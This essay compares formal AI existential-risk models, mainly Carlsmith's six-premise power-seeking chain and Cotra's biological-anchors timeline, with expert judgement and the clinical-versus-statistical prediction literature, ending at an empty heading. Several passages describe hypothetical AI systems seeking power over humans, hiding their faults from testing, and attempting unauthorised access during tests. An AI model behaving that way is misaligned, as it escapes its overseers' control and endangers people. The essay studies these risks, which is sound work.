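# Evaluating formal AI risk models whose conclusions conflict with expert judgement

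## Formal AI risk models and how they come to disagree with experts

A formal AI risk model is a set of explicit assumptions and calculations that other people can rerun to get a probability, a date or an expected loss for a catastrophe involving artificial intelligence. Researchers have built such models for existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nobody has observed one, so most of the models' inputs come from people's opinions about the separate steps.

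Expert judgement is a probability or verdict that a person gives without deriving it from a formal model. Researchers often obtain it through elicitation, a structured procedure for asking people for probabilities. They may ask specialists in AI or superforecasters, people selected for their record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions.

Formal models and expert judgement can give very different estimates for the same event. A forecaster might then follow the model, trust the experts, weigh both, or rely on neither. The sensible choice depends a good deal on how the model works and who disagrees with it.

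### Kinds of model

The simplest formal model is a chain of conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 20% chance of losing control of an AI system this decade, and that a loss of control would have a 10% chance of leading to disaster. The chance of disaster by this route is 0.20 × 0.10, or 2%. The 10% must be the chance of disaster given that control has already been lost, but it is easy to estimate something vaguer by mistake, particularly when a chain has five or six links.

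Every step in a chain must occur, so adding a step can never raise the final probability. Fault trees, which engineers use for nuclear plants and aircraft, can also represent alternative routes to the same event. The modeller starts from the unwanted event and works backwards through AND gates, where all the causes must occur, and OR gates, where any one is enough. Each extra route through an OR gate raises the probability. For example, if disaster can follow from the theft of an AI model (10%) or from a laboratory accident (20%), and the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.90 × 0.80, or 28%.

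A Bayesian network is more flexible still. Each uncertain quantity is a node, arrows run from each node to those it influences, and each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that feed into it. This flexibility matters when several steps share a cause. Suppose two safeguards each fail 30% of the time at a careless company and 10% of the time at a careful one, and the two kinds of company are equally common. Each safeguard fails 20% of the time overall, so simply multiplying gives a 4% chance that both fail. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 5%. The error is small here, but with six such safeguards, multiplying understates the chance that all of them fail by a factor of nearly six.

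In a simulation over time, the modeller tracks quantities such as computing power or the speed of AI research and updates them step by step according to fixed rules. A simulation can produce a date as well as a probability, and it can include feedback, as when better AI speeds up research on AI. In a toy version, the yearly chance of catastrophe starts at 1% and doubles every year. The chance of getting through four years is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92, about 86%, so the accumulated risk is about 14%. Two years later it has passed 50%, a result largely determined by the modeller's choice of doubling time.

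### Odds, log-odds and Monte Carlo simulation

Percentage points are a poor measure of changes in small risks. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so a probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so they are 0 for a probability of 50%, about −2.9 for 5%, and about +2.9 for 95%. Going from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by 0.70, whereas going from 50% to 51% raises them by only 0.04. This fits the intuition that doubling one's estimate of a small risk is a much bigger change of mind than moving from 50% to 51%.

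Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertainty about a model's inputs affects its results. The modeller runs the model many times, drawing the inputs at random from their distributions each time, and looks at the spread of results. Suppose a model multiplies the probabilities of two steps, and each probability is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Over many runs, the product is 0.04 about a quarter of the time, 0.16 half the time, and 0.64 the remaining quarter. The average is 0.25 and the median is 0.16. Both are valid summaries of the same simulation, so it helps to check which one a headline figure refers to.

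### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain in this field is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joe Carlsmith wrote as a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The model concerns AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, which Carlsmith calls APS systems. Advanced capability means that they outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. Agentic planning means that they make and carry out plans based on models of the world. Strategic awareness means that those models are reasonably accurate about what would result from gaining or losing power over humans. Carlsmith worries that such systems will seek power if their objectives are faulty, because power helps with almost any objective.

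Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
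| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, about 5%.

Carlsmith supports some of his numbers more fully than others. The 65% for the first premise comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which he does not argue for in the report, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. His 20% doubt about incentives comes mostly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems might do the valuable work without any one of them making plans based on a model of the whole world.

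Carlsmith seems least sure of the third premise. He expects a system that would never seek power on any input to be very hard to build. But the premise depends on how that difficulty compares with the difficulty of building flawed systems that people would still want to deploy, and he thinks ordinary testing would expose many of those unless they successfully hid their faults. On the fourth premise, he expects earlier, smaller failures to alarm people, and he thinks companies have plenty of reason to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake (roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina). He weighs this against competition between developers of varying caution. He gives the fifth premise only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage is still far from the end of human control. He admits he has thought little about the sixth.

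Carlsmith has since become more worried. In a note of May 2022 he put his overall probability above 10%, without giving new figures for the six premises. Readers can recalculate the earlier 5% estimate and dispute particular steps, but they can't do this with the newer figure, so outsiders can only treat it as expert judgement, even though Carlsmith also built a model. His most recent statement is in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), written when he left for the AI company Anthropic in November 2025. There he wrote that the technology has a "significant (read: double-digit) probability" of destroying humanity's entire future. He gave no date and did not restrict the claim to the six-premise scenario, so it can't be read as an update to the same forecast. The 50%, 60% and 10% chances of extinction in a later Carlsmith essay, *On restraining AI development for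 the sake of safety*, are payoffs in a hypothetical race between two countries, not forecasts.

### Doubt about the numbers and doubt about the shape

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers put into a model. In a model that only multiplies probabilities, changing one input changes the result by the same proportion, so anyone who would double Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise has to double his 5% total as well. When Carlsmith tried low-end and high-end values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Doubt about inputs can also change the result in less obvious ways. The pseudonymous essay "Dissolving" AI Risk put probability distributions on the same six premises and got 1.6%.

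Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right parts, connected in the right way. Varying the inputs doesn't capture it, because a missing part has no input to vary. Carlsmith lists several catastrophes that his premises don't cover. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, even though it was never attractive to deploy, or build one out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. A system that falls short of the APS definition might also seek power. He therefore calls the product a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and would add "a percentage point or two", an adjustment he describes as especially unprincipled. The calculation also excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI, or in which AI goes wrong without seeking power.

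This restriction is easy to forget. A reader who commented on the public draft, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), noticed that Carlsmith treated a 5% chance of catastrophe from scenarios in which all six premises hold as roughly equivalent to a 5% chance of catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI. The two are close only if other routes to such a catastrophe add very little probability.

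The forecaster Eli Lifland raises a deeper objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He says that Carlsmith breaks the problem down as a matter of avoiding catastrophe, when one could equally ask what it would take to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He suspects that this choice systematically lowers people's estimates, and he notes a similar worry from Nate Soares, another reviewer. Estimates that don't sound extreme can lead to very different risks under the two framings. If catastrophe needs six things to go wrong, and a cautious person gives each of them a 50% chance, the risk is under 2%. If safety needs four things to go right, and an equally cautious person gives each of them an 80% chance, the risk is 59%.

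Carlsmith anticipated part of this. He warns that people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and that they may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises will lower the total probability regardless of the facts. Six premises at 90% each, for example, multiply to 53%. He also points out that compressing an argument into one or two premises may hide how many things have to happen. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is mildly reassuring at best, because he supplied both sets of numbers and concedes that he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

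Others have divided the argument into different premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the premises as simpler claims, for instance that some capable AI systems will develop goals misaligned with human goals, and that some of those systems will seek power to achieve them. Neither claim includes a comparison of difficulty or a trillion-dollar threshold. Someone could accept both and still reject Carlsmith's third and fourth premises, so estimates for the two versions are not interchangeable.

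Model-builders in many fields distinguish verification, which checks that a calculation does what its builders say it does, from validation, which checks how well the model represents the part of the world for which people use it. Anybody with a calculator can verify Carlsmith's model in under a minute. Validating it is far harder, partly because of how the premises are worded. Carlsmith himself says they are not precise enough to forecast in the way a prediction market would require, and two careful people could watch the same events and disagree about whether the third premise had come true. For a simulation with thousands of lines of code, verification is serious work too, and it can't establish that the simulation represents the world well.

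### Who disagrees with the model

People who say that a model "conflicts with expert judgement" may have any of three situations in mind. They call for different responses.

A model's conclusion can conflict with the overall view of the people who supplied its inputs. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a blogger gives probabilities to eleven claims about AI and calculates a 37.5% chance of doom from them. (P(doom) is slang for a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) The result "seemed far too high" to him, so he applied several Bayes factors (numbers that multiply the odds) to allow for biases and for considerations outside the model. This lowered the probability to 3.38% and cut the odds by a factor of about seventeen, which is much larger than a correction would normally be. He is not a specialist and his figures are not evidence about AI, but this kind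 of conflict between a model and its maker's judgement is common.

An expert's overall estimate can also be higher than the figure a model produces from that expert's own inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave probabilities for the same six premises that multiply to about 44%, but his overall probability was 65%. He may have believed in routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out, and he also worried that long chains of premises mislead people. The two figures may not conflict if they refer to different events. If they refer to the same event, his beliefs are inconsistent, and we can tell without new facts about AI that a step, the model's structure or his overall estimate is wrong.

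A model can also conflict with the views of other specialists, who can disagree with its author without either side being inconsistent. Carlsmith's original 5% is low by the standards of some researchers at the AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. The disagreement is larger than the difference between the two percentages, because Hubinger's number should be lower than Carlsmith's. His event is narrower, since humanity can lose power without dying, and his deadline is more than thirty years earlier. But the estimates are also separated by five years of AI progress, and Carlsmith no longer held his 5% estimate by 2022. Some of the conflict therefore comes from comparing an old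 model with a new opinion, which makes the disagreement weaker than it looks.

Forecasters from outside the field have tended to give lower estimates than Carlsmith. When the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review his report, their combined estimate in 2023 was 1%, a fifth of his 5%. These forecasters may know less about AI than Carlsmith does but more about how often elaborate stories about the future come true. Carlsmith has similar doubts. He writes that his scenario strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", that visions of this type are generally wrong, and that the people he talks to most about AI are heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried to allow for these doubts, "hazily", when he chose his six probabilities, so a forecaster who lowers the 5% for the same reasons risks counting them twice.

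The same 5% is therefore too low for one set of critics and too high for another. Formal models do not consistently produce higher or lower risk estimates than experts do.

### Why waiting will not settle it

People can settle this sort of dispute about ordinary forecasts by counting how often the predicted events occur. A meteorologist's forecasts are well calibrated if her stated probabilities match those frequencies, so that it rains on about 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain. An existential catastrophe can happen at most once, so there is no frequency to compare with a forecast. Whether or not it happens, the outcome is compatible with a probability of 1%, 5% or 50%. Axios stated in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

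Reaching 2070 without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence about which forecast was better. If someone in 2021 considered Carlsmith's 5% and a rival figure of 1% equally credible, the 5% forecast gave this outcome a probability of 0.95 and the 1% forecast gave it 0.99. After half a century, the person should therefore favour the lower figure by 51 to 49, a shift of one percentage point. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favouring the higher figure by five to one, but that evidence would come too late to be of much use.

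Carlsmith chose 2070 partly so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see his claims "falsified or confirmed". They may well see whether the catastrophe happens, but that won't show them whether 5% was a reasonable probability for it in 2021. Some of the narrower questions underlying the premises are easier to answer, such as how often AI systems in testing try to get unauthorised access, because those events recur and people can count them. Carlsmith defends estimating a probability for the whole chain of premises on practical grounds. He has some sympathy with people who distrust any forecast about the distant future, but he thinks it possible to do better than "brute agnosticism". He also observes that people who care about the future often end up betting on it through their actions, whether or not they write down a number.

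## The case for following the model

Psychologists have spent decades comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas on questions whose answers later became known, and the formulas were usually at least as accurate. Nobody can score forecasts of an existential catastrophe this way, but if AI risk resembles those questions, a forecaster who finds a model's result implausible should normally revise their judgement rather than the model.

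### Formulas against experts

The debate goes back to the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of combining information about a person. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* describes the clinical method as informal thought, sometimes with discussion among colleagues, and the mechanical method as a fixed procedure such as an equation. AI researchers who talk until they agree on a probability are therefore using the clinical method, however expert they are. Meehl's book covered about 20 studies, and in every one the mechanical method did at least as well as the clinicians. In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reported in *Science* that the same pattern held across nearly 100 studies.

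*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), now the standard summary, is a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour. It found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate than clinicians' on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In a later preface, quoted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that the clinician did better in no more than 5% of these studies. In many of the others, clinicians and formulas were about equally accurate.

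Much of the explanation is that a formula gives the same weight to the same evidence every time, while people don't. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, observes that a clinician "has his days": boredom, tiredness and distraction lead him to judge identical cases differently, and this random variation can only make him less accurate.

Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), adds that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. His best example is a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom died. Expert doctors examined each patient's biopsy, recorded its features, and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had essentially no relation to how long the patients lived. But the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival once a statistician combined them in a formula.

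This is an attractive argument for models like Joe Carlsmith's six-premise chain. Carlsmith picked the considerations, judged them one at a time, and then combined his judgements arithmetically.

### Models built from an expert's own judgements

Unlike the doctors' formula, which came from survival records, an AI risk model takes its numbers mostly from people's opinions. The closest parallel is a technique psychologists call bootstrapping. A researcher asks an expert to judge many cases, finds the weighted sum of the available evidence that best reproduces the expert's verdicts, and then uses that formula in place of the expert. The researcher never needs to know the right answers.

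Goldberg built formulas to imitate 29 clinical psychologists, who had each judged from 11 personality-test scores whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated in 86% of comparisons. When he built the formulas from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of comparisons.

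His mathematics explains how an imitation can beat the original. All the quantities are correlations, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none:

- Rₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum of the test scores predicts the true diagnosis.
- Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's verdicts.
- G is the agreement between the predictions of those two weighted sums.
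- C is the agreement between what the two sums leave unexplained, so it picks up any valid insight that a weighted sum can't express.

The formula's accuracy is G × Rₑ, and the psychologist's is G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²). With the average values in the study (G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77, C = 0.08), the formula's accuracy is 0.31 and the psychologist's is about 0.29, close to the 0.28 that Goldberg measured. Departing from their own formula lowers typical psychologists' accuracy by about 0.07, and the insight in those departures raises it by only about 0.05.

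Goldberg intended the method for situations where outcomes are missing, such as that of a suicide prevention worker who only occasionally learns what happened to callers. He had to test it where the diagnoses were known, and thought it reasonable to assume that the result would carry over. Colin Camerer went further in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981), concluding that these formulas improve judgements "slightly" under almost any realistic conditions, and that people can therefore apply them blindly where nobody can measure the outcome. This is about the strongest support the older literature offers for following an AI risk model.

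Dawes reports a comparison that casts doubt on the idea that the formulas work because they capture the experts' wisdom. He and Bernard Corrigan replaced the experts' weights first with random ones, keeping only the direction in which each piece of evidence pointed, and then with equal ones. The table gives the average correlation with the truth.

| Task | Experts | Formulas imitating them | Random weights | Equal weights |
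|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the experts' weights, and equal weights did better in every row. The experts contributed a list of relevant evidence and the knowledge of which way each item pointed. The rest of the accuracy came from adding up the evidence consistently.

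Bootstrapping has one well-known apparent failure. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 companies would go bankrupt. They were right about 74% of the time, against 72% for the formulas imitating them. But after Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, several of which had very lopsided distributions, 72% of the formulas beat the loan officers they imitated. Dawes thinks this vindicates bootstrapping, and he is probably right. But the result depended on a technical choice about how to express the inputs, which Goldberg could defend by pointing to the actual bankruptcies. An AI risk modeller who faces a similar choice has no comparable record of outcomes to check it against.

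### Obvious errors and broken legs

Goldberg had also devised a simple formula for telling psychosis from neurosis, and according to Dawes nobody had ever produced a clinician who did better. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried the formula, then dropped it because it "made obvious errors". It must have made errors, since its correlation with the true diagnosis was only 0.44, but the clinicians made more and presumably found their own less obvious. Someone who rejects an AI risk model because its answer seems absurd may be doing the same thing. The absurdity is some evidence against the model, but the person should ask how often their sense of absurdity has been right on similar questions.

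Experts are sometimes right to overrule a formula, though. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts very reliably whether a man will go to the cinema on a given night. If we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula, because the injury will keep him at home and broken legs are too rare for the formula to include.

Business forecasters often overrule formulas, and their records show how well this works. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies where software produced a first forecast and managers could then change it. An earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), describes the companies in more detail. Three were manufacturers, of drugs, food and household goods, whose managers changed between 61% and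 92% of their monthly forecasts. The fourth was a retailer, whose managers changed only 8% to 14% of their weekly ones. The software mostly extrapolated from past sales, and the managers met to discuss factors it didn't take into account, such as planned promotions and the weather.

The changes improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. This supports the use of judgement, and anyone who cites Meehl against all adjustments has to account for it. But while larger changes tended to bring larger improvements, small ones often made forecasts worse. Managers who raised a forecast were much less likely to improve it than managers who lowered one, and more often moved it in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues take this as a sign of optimism.

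The large changes may more often have reflected a definite event, while the small ones were tinkering. Earlier experiments that Fildes and colleagues review fit this explanation. People adjusted forecasts even when they had no extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in random variation. In one experiment they kept doing so while a display showed them that their adjustments were losing them money. Their changes usually helped when they had reliable information about an event that the formula had missed.

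Together with Meehl's example, this suggests a test for overriding a model. The expert should be able to name a specific, checkable fact that the model doesn't already account for and that would change the answer a lot. It should also be a fact the expert would have raised whatever number the model produced. Without this last condition, people will look for broken legs only when they dislike the result. Dawes makes a similar complaint about university admissions. A committee that admits a low-scoring applicant because of some special talent rejects a higher-scoring one, who might have turned out to have an equally impressive talent if anyone had looked. Likewise, a forecaster who thinks a 40% risk is too high and looks for safeguards the model omits should spend as long looking for omitted dangers.

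Most of the reasons people give for rejecting AI risk models fail the broken-leg test. The blogger who overruled his own model because its answer seemed too high appealed mainly to general biases. His adjustment was large, but size was a helpful sign in the sales data only because large adjustments tended to have good reasons behind them. The observation that elaborate stories about the future rarely come true is a better reason, but it also fails the test because Carlsmith had already tried to allow for it.

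A forecaster who learned of an enforced international ban on building AI systems that plan could keep Carlsmith's model, lower the probability that people will have strong incentives to build and deploy these systems, and multiply again. Meehl's formula for predicting cinema visits can't account for a broken leg so easily, because its weights come from past data in which broken legs hardly appear. Nobody fitted Carlsmith's probabilities to data, so anyone can change a premise or add a missing route to catastrophe. This strengthens the case for following the model in one respect. An expert who knows something decisive should usually be able to say where it belongs in the calculation, and if they can't, their confidence in the overall answer deserves some suspicion.

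### How much of this carries over to AI

The formulas in these studies are trusted because they performed well on hundreds or thousands of cases with known outcomes. A model of AI catastrophe has no such record, and nobody can compile one in time. The closest available test is to score simple algorithms against people on short-run questions, like some of those in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting competition. So we can't claim that AI risk models have been shown to be more accurate than experts. At most, we can say that they share some features with methods that proved accurate elsewhere.

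Dawes anticipated the objection that his evidence concerned short-term outcomes. He replied that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that he saw no reason why formulas should lose accuracy faster than people do. He also noted that critics had had 25 years to produce a counterexample. That was a fair challenge in psychology, but it doesn't work for AI risk, because neither side has a correctly predicted AI catastrophe to cite.

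The older studies have less in common with AI risk modelling than they first appear to. They mostly measured correlation, which shows whether the higher scores went to the right cases. If a psychologist doubled every score, the correlation would stay the same. Dawes defends this measure by arguing that most decisions are comparative, as when a university picks the best applicants. But a dispute about whether the risk from AI is 5% or 50% is about the absolute level for a single case, which correlation doesn't measure. The older research is more relevant when a forecaster uses an AI risk model to make comparisons, such as which of several safeguards would reduce the risk most.

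The arithmetic is different too. Weighted sums are not very sensitive to errors, which is why random weights did so well, but products are. Suppose an expert's estimates of six quantities are each typically off by 20%, in either direction and independently. Averaging six such numbers of similar size reduces the typical error to about 8%, while multiplying them increases it to roughly 50%. Bootstrapping also removes an expert's random variation by fitting one formula to many verdicts, whereas Carlsmith's chain takes a single probability for each premise, including any effect of his mood that day. The calculation is consistent once the inputs are fixed, but much of the inconsistency arises when choosing them.

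The comparisons also gave the formula and the expert the same information, and Dawes limits his claim to such cases. A critic of an AI risk model may be drawing on things the modeller never considered, much as the sales managers knew about promotions. The critic should explain what those things are, but difficulty explaining them does not make them irrelevant.

It also matters whether the model conflicts with one person or with many. Goldberg averaged the verdicts of all 29 psychologists and got a correlation of 0.35, better than the 0.31 of the typical formula. A formula he built to imitate the average did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the random variation. This finding doesn't support overruling the combined estimate of a large panel, at least if its members judged independently.

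The strongest argument for following a formal model is that its assumptions are explicit. A critic can identify the assumption they reject and propose a different value, and others can check whether that value is reasonable. Everyone then gets the same new total from that value, including people who dislike the result. This is a good reason to make experts dispute the model's steps before they reject its conclusion, but a much weaker reason to believe the conclusion, because a consistent and fully explicit model can still be wrong by a factor of ten.

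## The case for trusting expert judgement

Experts can reasonably reject an AI risk model because of its result if they have more reason to trust their knowledge of the subject than to trust the model. A bookkeeper reasons the same way when her spreadsheet shows a corner shop earning more than a national supermarket chain. She knows enough about corner shops to be sure that something is wrong before she has checked a single formula, so she looks for a mistake such as a misplaced decimal point.

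### How a conclusion can count against its premises

If a set of premises entails a conclusion, the conclusion is true whenever all the premises are, so it must be at least as probable as the premises together. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a model's premises are all true and 95% sure that its conclusion is false. She gives the conclusion a 5% chance, but her view of the premises commits her to at least 80%, so she has to change something. She could raise her confidence in the conclusion to at least 80%, cut her confidence in the premises to 5% or less, or adjust both until they are consistent. The choice depends not on logic alone but on which opinion has better support.

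A person can also find every premise convincing and still reject the conclusion without contradicting herself. If a model has twenty independent premises and each is 95% likely, the chance that all of them hold is 36%. So a long argument with no obvious weak step may still deserve less trust than a firm opinion about its conclusion.

Most AI risk models produce a probability, which is harder to call true or false, but a surprising result can still count against the model. To use invented numbers, suppose a forecaster thinks a model is 50% likely to be sound. She expects a sound model to give an extreme result 5% of the time and a flawed one to do so 30% of the time, because one bad input can push the answer almost anywhere. The chance that the model is sound and gives an extreme result is 0.50 × 0.05, or 2.5%. The chance that it is flawed and gives an extreme result is 0.50 × 0.30, or 15%.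 Once she sees an extreme result, the probability that the model is sound is 2.5/(2.5 + 15), or about 14%.

The 5% in this calculation comes from her own judgement of the subject. If the truth often surprises people in her field, sound models should often surprise them too, so the figure should be higher. At 20%, her trust would fall only from 50% to 40%. If careful reviewers had already made her 90% confident in the model, the original figures would leave her at 60%.

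### The biological-anchors forecast

The best-documented dispute of this kind is about when "transformative AI" will arrive. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, drafted a forecast in 2020. She defined transformative AI as software with at least as profound an effect as the Industrial Revolution, which she took to mean roughly a tenfold acceleration in world economic growth. Her model estimates the year when an AI project could first afford the computation needed to train such a system.

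Nobody knew how much computation the training would need, so Cotra took several guesses from biology, which she called anchors. One of the lowest was the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. The highest was the computation all animal brains have performed over evolution. The anchors in between were based on training artificial neural networks comparable to the brain, which would need more training if they had to learn tasks that take years rather than seconds. Her central estimates for the different anchors ran from about 10²⁸ to about 10⁴¹ arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, had needed about 10²³.

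Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them. She then assumed that better algorithms would steadily reduce the computation needed, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets increased the amount available. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

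Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the future of AI since the 1990s, rejects the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) because it assumes that a brain's use of computation tells us how much an AI will need. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. This comparison is obviously absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know less about it. In his view, the computation required depends on how much researchers understand about building minds, which nobody can plot on a graph.

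Yudkowsky also tested the model against the past. Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a task every two or three years. He calculated that this made the algorithms of 2021 about fifty times as efficient as those of 2006. If so, researchers using 2006 methods could have matched any AI achievement of 2021 with fifty times the computation, which he did not believe.

Yudkowsky's third complaint was about the model's answer. Cotra's median forecast put powerful AI about thirty years away, which fits "Platt's law", Charles Platt's half-serious generalisation that forecasters always put it thirty years away. Yudkowsky suspected that adjustable inputs had allowed the model to produce a number that merely sounded reasonable.

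Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of this missed the point, because the model gives a "soft upper bound" on the date, not a precise estimate. Cotra had estimated when one expensive, brute-force route to transformative AI would become affordable, and AI will arrive sooner if someone finds a cheaper route first. She had already warned in her report that the model probably overstated the chances for very early dates such as 2025, when a lack of data or testing might hold developers back. It probably understated them for distant dates such as 2075, by which time researchers might well have found another route.

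Karnofsky was also unimpressed by Platt's law. He thought past forecasts fitted it poorly. His own median was about 2060, forty years after the report, and other people he knew had used the same report to reach estimates of fifteen years or less.

Karnofsky's defence works only if the expensive route leads to transformative AI. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and guessed that a brain-sized system built exactly like GPT-3 would level off at about the ability he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design, with decades of further innovation, probably would work. Evidence about AI could bear on this disagreement, and most arguments over a headline date don't identify one like it.

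Yudkowsky conceded that if the model was worthless, he could not use it to show that AI would come sooner than 2050. He therefore argued separately that the model provided very little information about dates and that his own picture of AI implied the model's dates were too late. Experts who reject a model often don't separate these two claims, even though discrediting a forecast of 2050 gives no reason to expect AI in 2035.

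### How the two sides look in 2026

Transformative AI has not arrived, so we can't yet score Cotra's forecast, but we can check its inputs. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an Astral Codex Ten essay from February 2026, does this using John Crox's analysis of data from the research organisation Epoch AI. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of her model in 2023, both expected "effective" computation, the amount available multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, effective computation increases 140,000-fold over five years, compared with 600-fold at the expected rate.

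The two forecasters had been about right on spending and chip prices but badly wrong about algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% they expected. Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She lowered the rate because she suspected that progress would be slower on a broader task, and she admitted spending less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Her judgement therefore made the least accurate input worse, although the unadjusted figure would also have been much too low.

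The assumed growth rate of effective computation can move a forecast by roughly a decade. If transformative AI needs a trillion times more effective computation than developers had in 2020, reaching that level would take about 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, the model's estimate for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

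Other forecasts have moved the same way. By 2022, Cotra had already brought her own median forward to 2040. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her January predictions about software engineering already felt much too conservative. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. These forecasts make 2052 look late, though they are opinions about different milestones and could all be wrong.

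If so, Yudkowsky was right to reject the date. His reasons have held up less well, because progress has come mostly from giving deep learning more computation, and no new approach has replaced it. AI systems have also gone far beyond GPT-4. This doesn't strictly refute his guess about levelling off, since developers have changed the methods as well as the scale, notably by letting systems use more computation on each problem. His comparison with 2006 has held up best, because it implied that algorithms improve much faster than Cotra assumed.

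In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky summed up his reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know", and added that her premises were clearly false. Commenters objected that he had made predictions of his own. In 2017 he bet at even odds, perhaps not entirely seriously, that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. That date may yet prove too early.

Another commenter compared Cotra's model with unaided judgement on the narrower question of spending on training runs. In 2020 the model predicted that companies would spend $1 billion on single training runs by 2025. In 2022, superforecasters predicted a maximum of $35 million for 2024 and only $300 million for 2050. Anyone who rejected the model because its spending forecast sounded absurd would have rejected one of its best parts.

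### The multiple-stage fallacy

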